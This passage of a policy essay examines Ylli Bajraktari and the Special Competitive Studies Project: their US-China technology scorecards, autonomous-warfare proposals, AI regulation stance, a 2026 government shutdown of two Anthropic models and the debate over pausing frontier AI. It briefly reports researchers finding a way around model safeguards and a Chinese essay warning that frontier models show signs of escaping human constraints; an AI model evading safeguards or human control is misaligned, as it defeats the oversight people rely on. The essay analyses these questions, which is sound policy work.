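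In 2022 SCSP divided the work of such a council into coordination, analysis and action, and was willing to house the three separately. The analysis part came closest to becoming law, when a proposal for an office to compare American and foreign technology reached the Senate version of the intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2023. In January 2025 SCSP published its own comparison of the United States and China. It explained in *Welcome to the Arena* (2025) that this was partly to show the incoming Trump administration what a council might produce. In 2026 SCSP still described the council as "potential".

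Companies lobby for chip factories, which bring jobs to particular states, while a coordinating council mostly takes authority away from existing departments. SCSP could write a version of the council's reports itself, but it had no power to settle disputes between departments.

Bajraktari has overstated the commission's successes. He told the CFR audience that it was "able to pass fifty-five pieces of legislation" and counted the CHIPS Act among them, although the chip subsidies already had other backers.

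### Offset-X and automated war

An offset strategy uses technology to cancel out a rival's military strengths without matching the size of its forces. Bajraktari had worked on the Third Offset with Work, who sat on SCSP's board of advisers. The first version of Offset-X, in 2022, called for small units that could fight while spread out, close teamwork between people and machines, better software, and forces that could keep operating under attack.

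The 2025 revision, whose staff authors included Ylber Bajraktari, takes a darker view and gives machines a larger role in war. It replaces "competition" with "confrontation" to describe relations with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Drawing on visits to the front in Ukraine, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari wrote in their letter that the world was moving "from a war with machines to a war of machines". They proposed a system in which sensors collect information, AI analyses it and swarms of cheap drones act on it, faster than any force that needs a person to make each decision.

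Lyons and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to put at least 1% of its budget into a flexible innovation fund and to build the capacity to produce weapons quickly in a war instead of relying on stockpiles. They also proposed a joint command for developing new ways of fighting and a digital command with its own corps.

The report opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. Months of Chinese exercises wear down American readiness as ships need repairs and other crises distract Washington. China then attacks with cyber operations, drones and unmanned vessels. The attack surprises the Americans because they misjudge what the Chinese forces intend, even though they can see them. Schmidt and Bajraktari say in their letter that sensors have made surprise attacks incredibly difficult, but more sensors would not obviously prevent this kind of mistake, and faster weapons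 could make it worse.

NSCAI had spent much of its chapter on autonomous weapons explaining when a person should authorise an attack. In their letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari say only AI can overcome human limits in handling so much information, but do not say where in their proposed system a person would give approval. This matters because the speed they want comes largely from removing human decisions.

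### Measuring who is ahead

SCSP has compared the United States and China three times, most recently in its 2026 Tech Scorecard. The scorecard covers five dimensions: innovation, industrial capacity, the market, talent and "national leverage" (how well a government uses its power to help an industry). For each technology, analysts choose suitable measures and rate the importance of each as high, medium or low. They collect data, score each country from 1 to 5 on every measure, and judge the direction of the trend. They then use a weighted average to score each country on each dimension. SCSP deliberately calculates no overall score, leaving experts to decide who leads.

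Choosing different measures for different technologies is reasonable. CSIS's *Tech Edge* similarly argues that high-end machine tools need patient investors and constant training, while rare earths need processing plants and coordinated supply chains. But choosing measures this way leaves plenty of room for judgement, and SCSP acknowledges that its Chinese data may be missing or wrong.

| Technology | 2022 | January 2025 | 2026 |
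|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Small US lead, with China catching up quickly | US lead, narrowing | Not scored |
| Quantum | Modest US lead in computing | US lead, narrowing | Slight US lead, narrowing |
| Biotechnology | Modest US lead | US lead in synthetic biology, but China better at commercialisation | US lead, including in commercialisation, narrowing |
| Batteries | China leads | China leads | Not scored |
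| 5G | China leads | China leads | Not scored |

SCSP warned in 2022 that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology and quantum computing to China. In 2026 it still judged the United States to be ahead in both, and still described the gap as narrowing. SCSP wrote in 2025 that China excelled at turning biotechnology into products, but its *State of Competition* (2026) puts the United States ahead in this too. SCSP says it has changed its method since 2025, so it is hard to know how much of the difference reflects a real shift between the two countries.

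The 2026 scorecards cover quantum technology, biotechnology, robotics, autonomous vehicles and small modular reactors, which are compact nuclear plants. The United States leads in reactor design, but China is faster at turning designs into working reactors. Supplying electricity for AI may therefore be another area where the United States can invent the technology but struggles to build it. None of the five covers AI models or chips, the technologies that matter most to Bajraktari's argument.

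China's lead is clearest in factory robots, where it is ahead in every dimension except innovation. SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* reports that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, which lowered costs and produced data for improving the robots. China also recently filed five times as many humanoid robot patents as the United States. This is good evidence for the feedback loop, though the Chinese state is doing a lot to start it. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* describes Beijing using state-owned companies as early customers, so that robot makers get orders and operating data before their machines can compete commercially.

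In autonomous vehicles, however, wider adoption has not yet given China the better car. According to SCSP's *The Autonomous Vehicle Crossroads*, a Chinese robotaxi costs about $40,000 to make and an American one $130,000 to $200,000, and China makes over 90% of the world's lidar, the laser sensors that many of these cars use. But Waymo reports about 20 million miles for each airbag deployment, against 6.2 million for China's Baidu Apollo, and SCSP thinks the trend in innovation still favours the United States.

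Quantum technology is even harder to reconcile with the theory. SCSP's *The Quantum Competition* (2026) puts the United States ahead in four of the five dimensions. The United States has a strong private market and had deployed between 39 and 73 quantum computers by 2025, compared with 15 to 18 known in China. But its lead is shrinking. China's share of the most-cited research has doubled to about 23%, while the American share has stayed at 35%.

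The cases suggest that the loop works best for goods that get cheaper with mass production. Even for those goods, revenue is only part of the explanation. China had 18 times as much battery-making capacity as America in 2023 but, according to SCSP, used less than 40% of it. State support had paid for far more factories than demand required.

The scorecard also counts the absence of SCSP's preferred policy as a weakness without first showing that the policy works. It puts China ahead on "national leverage" in robots, vehicles and quantum technology, largely because China has a coordinated national strategy, which SCSP wants the United States to adopt. America's position in quantum technology suggests that a country can lead without such a strategy, at least for a time. Bajraktari has a stake in the matter because he co-chairs, with senators Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján, a commission that SCSP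 launched in March 2026 to write a national quantum strategy.

Other organisations reach very different totals. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025) reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute has China leading in 57 of 64 technologies. That tracker counts influential research papers, so it can miss strengths in products and private investment. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that comparing only chips, leading models and cloud computing overstates the US position, because it leaves out raw materials, energy and the devices that run AI. SCSP's broader approach is a sensible response to both problems, even if its 1-to-5 scores make the results look more precise than they are.

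### The AI+ Expo

SCSP takes its case to a wider audience at the AI+ Expo in Washington, which it first held in May 2024 as the AI Expo for National Competitiveness. The lead sponsor that year was Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The US military and dozens of its contractors had stands. Caroline Haskins wrote a scathing account of the event for The Guardian, describing it as an AI warfare conference.

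The mix of people was deliberate. In its 2022 report, SCSP said it wanted to bring companies, government, universities, civil society and allies together "for a common purpose", and innovation power requires officials to know what companies can build. But companies at such events also want to sell to the officials they meet. SCSP argues on strategic grounds that the Pentagon should buy commercial AI faster, which would also be very good for its sponsor's business.

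## His position on AI safety, regulation and the speed of development

Bajraktari wants the government to regulate the uses of AI that matter most to society and otherwise to help American companies move quickly. He told the Senate this in 2023, and SCSP took much the same position two years later, when it welcomed President Trump's plan to cut AI regulation. By 2026 people in Washington were arguing about whether the most advanced models are themselves dangerous and whether their makers should slow down, questions this position barely covers.

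### Regulating uses of AI

Bajraktari made five requests in his written statement to the Senate, the last of which was about governance. He also asked for a higher cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers and for a national pool of data and computing power. The pool was meant partly to help researchers and students develop safe AI and partly to keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies.

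For the near term, he wanted agencies to regulate AI sector by sector with the powers they already had. They could not check every model or tool, so he asked them to focus on uses that were "highly consequential to society", whether beneficial or harmful. In the longer term, a central authority could deal with problems that span several sectors and fill any gaps. He did not say when Congress should create it or what should prompt the decision.

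The same year, SCSP and researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a framework for identifying highly consequential uses of AI. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. This use is highly consequential because errors could kill people and a good system could save them. Health regulators would concentrate on it and leave alone the software that schedules the hospital's cleaners. Because they would count the lives the system saved as well as the harm it did, they might respond to a few mistakes by supervising it more closely instead of banning it.

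The approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which one person may use to write a letter and another to break into a bank's computers. No sector regulator is responsible for the model as a whole. Bajraktari left that problem to the future central authority. He did not ask Congress to license developers, require tests before release or limit the training of new models.

He argued that governments that balance innovation with safety "will gain a competitive advantage", much as NSCAI had treated reliability as a condition of adoption. This is true when safety makes people more willing to use a product, but not when a safety measure adds months of delay and a rival skips it, the case that divided Washington three years later.

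### Support for the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 SCSP (2025) welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as "a critical step" for American competitiveness. Bajraktari then introduced a longer analysis to SCSP's newsletter readers in *Winning the AI Race*. The analysis is written in the organisation's voice, so it is better evidence of SCSP's position than of his own, but he presented it under his name.

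Under the plan, officials would remove or simplify federal rules that hold back AI. Agencies that fund AI work would consider a state's AI regulations before giving that state money, so a state with strict laws might lose funding. The administration would also change Federal Trade Commission investigations that might have placed too much liability on AI companies. SCSP said this last change was consistent with its own advice to focus oversight on high-consequence uses.

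That is unconvincing. Bajraktari's position in 2023 relied on existing regulators to manage AI until a central authority could fill the gaps. The commission, which protects consumers, is one of the few regulators with powers across many sectors. Limiting its investigations before the central authority exists widens the gaps, and the newsletter does not mention that authority.

SCSP gave safety some attention, noting the plan's support for research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and for red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Federal departments would also develop new tests and prepare to respond to AI incidents. Officials could learn a good deal about a dangerous model from these measures, but none of those SCSP listed would let them stop a company from releasing one.

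SCSP also repeated its view that the plan should aim to secure American leadership, "culminating in the achievement of prosperous and secure artificial general intelligence", and called this objective necessary. Much of the objective depends on the system being secure, but the newsletter does not explain how anyone would know that it was.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The gap in the government's powers became obvious less than a year later. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and did not restore public access to Fable 5 until 30 June.

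Martijn Rasser gave the fullest response from Bajraktari's circle. According to SCSP, the two men present the live programme President's Tech Brief together. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reported that the order followed a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive and a former NSCAI commissioner, had passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. It was unclear whether any third party had checked the findings. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

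The legal basis was also doubtful. The department relied on a 2018 export control law, but a model on an American server doesn't leave the country when a foreigner types a question into it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier AI. It would have new legal powers for emergencies, apply remedies in proportion to the problem, and treat all developers alike. Allied governments might eventually recognise its findings. He expects critics to say that industry would capture the agency or politicians would misuse it. He answers that the June order already allowed one company's unchecked claims about another to determine what the public could use. This is a good argument for having a process, but it doesn't settle how much risk the agency should accept before it blocks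 a model.

Rasser's proposal goes further than Bajraktari's Senate statement, because the agency would examine models as well as uses and Congress would create it now. Rasser wrote under his own name, and his article does not commit Bajraktari or SCSP. SCSP's newsletter covered the episode under a headline about "the White House's First AI Shutdown", according to SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026). Other titles that year included "Frontier AI, Smart Regulation, & Keeping America Number One" and "Don't Break the Engine of American Innovation". These titles are not a policy, but they suggest that SCSP was still pairing regulation with the AI race.

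Congress has since moved closer to Rasser's idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest of the three on releases, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The bills and the White House's instruction would both go well beyond the sector-by-sector approach that Bajraktari recommended for the near term, and would introduce the central authority sooner than he proposed.

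### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the growth of frontier AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, with the right to publish their findings. He also asked democracies to coordinate and wanted antitrust protection for companies that agreed to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views.

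Trump called the campaign against AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this bad politics as well as bad policy, and cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

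SCSP covered the argument in an edition of the President's Tech Brief called "The Week Everyone Picked a Side on AI". The edition's summary on Reletter's directory page, *Special Competitive Studies Project*, describes a call to slow down and the retort "then slow yourselves down". It also reports that the loudest demands for a crackdown came from opposite ends of politics, but does not indicate which side SCSP was on.

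Bajraktari's own position is also unclear. In his Senate statement and the newsletters he introduced on the Action Plan and on China, he gives no view on a pause or on the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. He may have discussed both on the live programme he presents twice a week. His general case for speed suggests that he would oppose a pause by the United States alone, but this is an inference, and he could still support a pause that China joined.

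Channing Lee, SCSP's director for global partnerships, wrote the 29 September newsletter on China, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, and Bajraktari wrote only the introduction. Lee (2026) argues that Americans disagree about how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it, while in China the tension is between control and speed. The Communist Party wants AI to spread quickly through the economy, but worries that it will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order.

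Lee's best evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included the risk that a convincing fake video of a senior leader might cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, and did not call for slower development. The government's "AI+" programme aims for AI agents and similar tools to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee acknowledges that some Chinese researchers and regulators take loss of control seriously, but she thinks they have far less power than the security and industrial ministries.

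### What a three-month pause would cost

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends heavily on how far ahead it is. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

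These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they are only a stand-in for the gap between the two countries. Still, they are good enough for a rough calculation. A three-month gap means that the best Chinese model can do today what the best American model could do three months ago. If American companies stop improving their models while China continues, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause multiplied by China's speed, where 1 is its usual pace:

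lead after the pause = lead before − (months of pause × China's speed)

| During a three-month American pause | Overall lead afterwards | Cybersecurity lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its usual pace (speed 1) | None | 3 to 4 months |
| A shortage of chips halves China's pace (speed 0.5) | 1.5 months | 4.5 to 5.5 months |
| China pauses too (speed 0) | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |

A unilateral three-month pause would therefore erase the overall US lead, and a six-month pause would put China three months ahead if it kept its pace. On Sacks's estimate, the United States would still be three to six months ahead after a three-month pause.

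The second row needs some explanation because a pause would not by itself deprive China of American chips, though export controls might. SCSP supports stricter enforcement of those controls, including technology that checks where advanced chips end up. If the controls work, the United States would lose less ground to China by pausing, so one of SCSP's favourite policies would weaken the case against slowing down.

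Dependence on American models would have a different effect, slowing Chinese companies only once they had nothing better to copy. Those that rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, would still have three months of American progress to copy during a pause, so they might catch up at full speed. If China's pace then halved, it would end a six-month pause one and a half months ahead instead of three.

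The calculation may overstate the loss. It uses models the public can buy, but the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released. A pause in developing frontier models also need not stop hospitals, factories or the armed forces from adopting existing ones. In SCSP's own theory, innovation power depends on adopting technology as well as inventing it.

### Would China slow down too?

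Supporters of a slowdown want the outcome in the third row of the table, a joint pause that preserves the American lead in full. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, rejects the choice between racing and surrendering. It argues that if the United States wants to pause or pace frontier AI, it must make a serious effort to make China show restraint too. This argument is difficult for Bajraktari to dismiss because it accepts that the American lead matters.

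Lee's essay is the closest SCSP has come to a reply. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". If Lee is right about who has power in Beijing, the concerns of a few scientists will not lead to a pause.

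This is difficult partly because Americans often present restraint as a way to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons for promoting that view. But a deal that froze an American lead would require China to accept second place, and Chinese leaders would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

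Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser challenged a different part of the race argument on Lawfare, a national security law site, in July 2026. They accept that Europe shows the risks of too much regulation, but they deny that China is racing without any. China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, on top of earlier ones for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Every service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025.

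Chinese companies go through a review before release and are, on Raschka's figures, only three months behind. This is strong evidence against the claim that any such review would let China win the AI race. Lee's distinction between control and safety limits what this evidence shows. She writes that Chinese developers worry most about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which is different from testing whether a model could escape human control. China's example therefore supports the kind of review Rasser wants more than it supports a pause.

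Concern about loss of control also appears to have reached more powerful people in China than Lee's account suggests. In November 2026 *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not show that China would agree to slow down, but it makes it harder to assume that China would refuse to discuss an agreement.

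### What a lead is worth

Even a secure lead may be worth less than Bajraktari suggests. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. It says a country also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI leads to something useful such as profit or success in war. SCSP can fairly reply that innovation power, which stresses adoption, is meant to supply this. But if the benefits come from adoption, being a few months behind on the best model matters less.

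The best counter-argument is that AI now speeds up its own development. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work. If that share keeps rising, the leader could widen its lead quickly, and a month's delay might matter more in 2027 than it did in 2023. This would supply a mechanism for Bajraktari's claim that leads compound, which has mostly lacked one.

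It would also make haste more dangerous, because people would have less time to check each new system and AI would do more of the work of building the next one. The race argument depends on whoever builds the most powerful AI being able to control it. If they can't, the United States could win the race without gaining the power that winning was supposed to bring.

A supporter of the race could answer that a lead improves safety, because a country comfortably ahead of its rival can stop when a system looks dangerous without falling behind. That would be a reason to build a lead, provided that the country was willing to give up some of it by stopping. In his Senate statement, Bajraktari names no danger that would justify stopping, and SCSP names none in its newsletter on the Action Plan.
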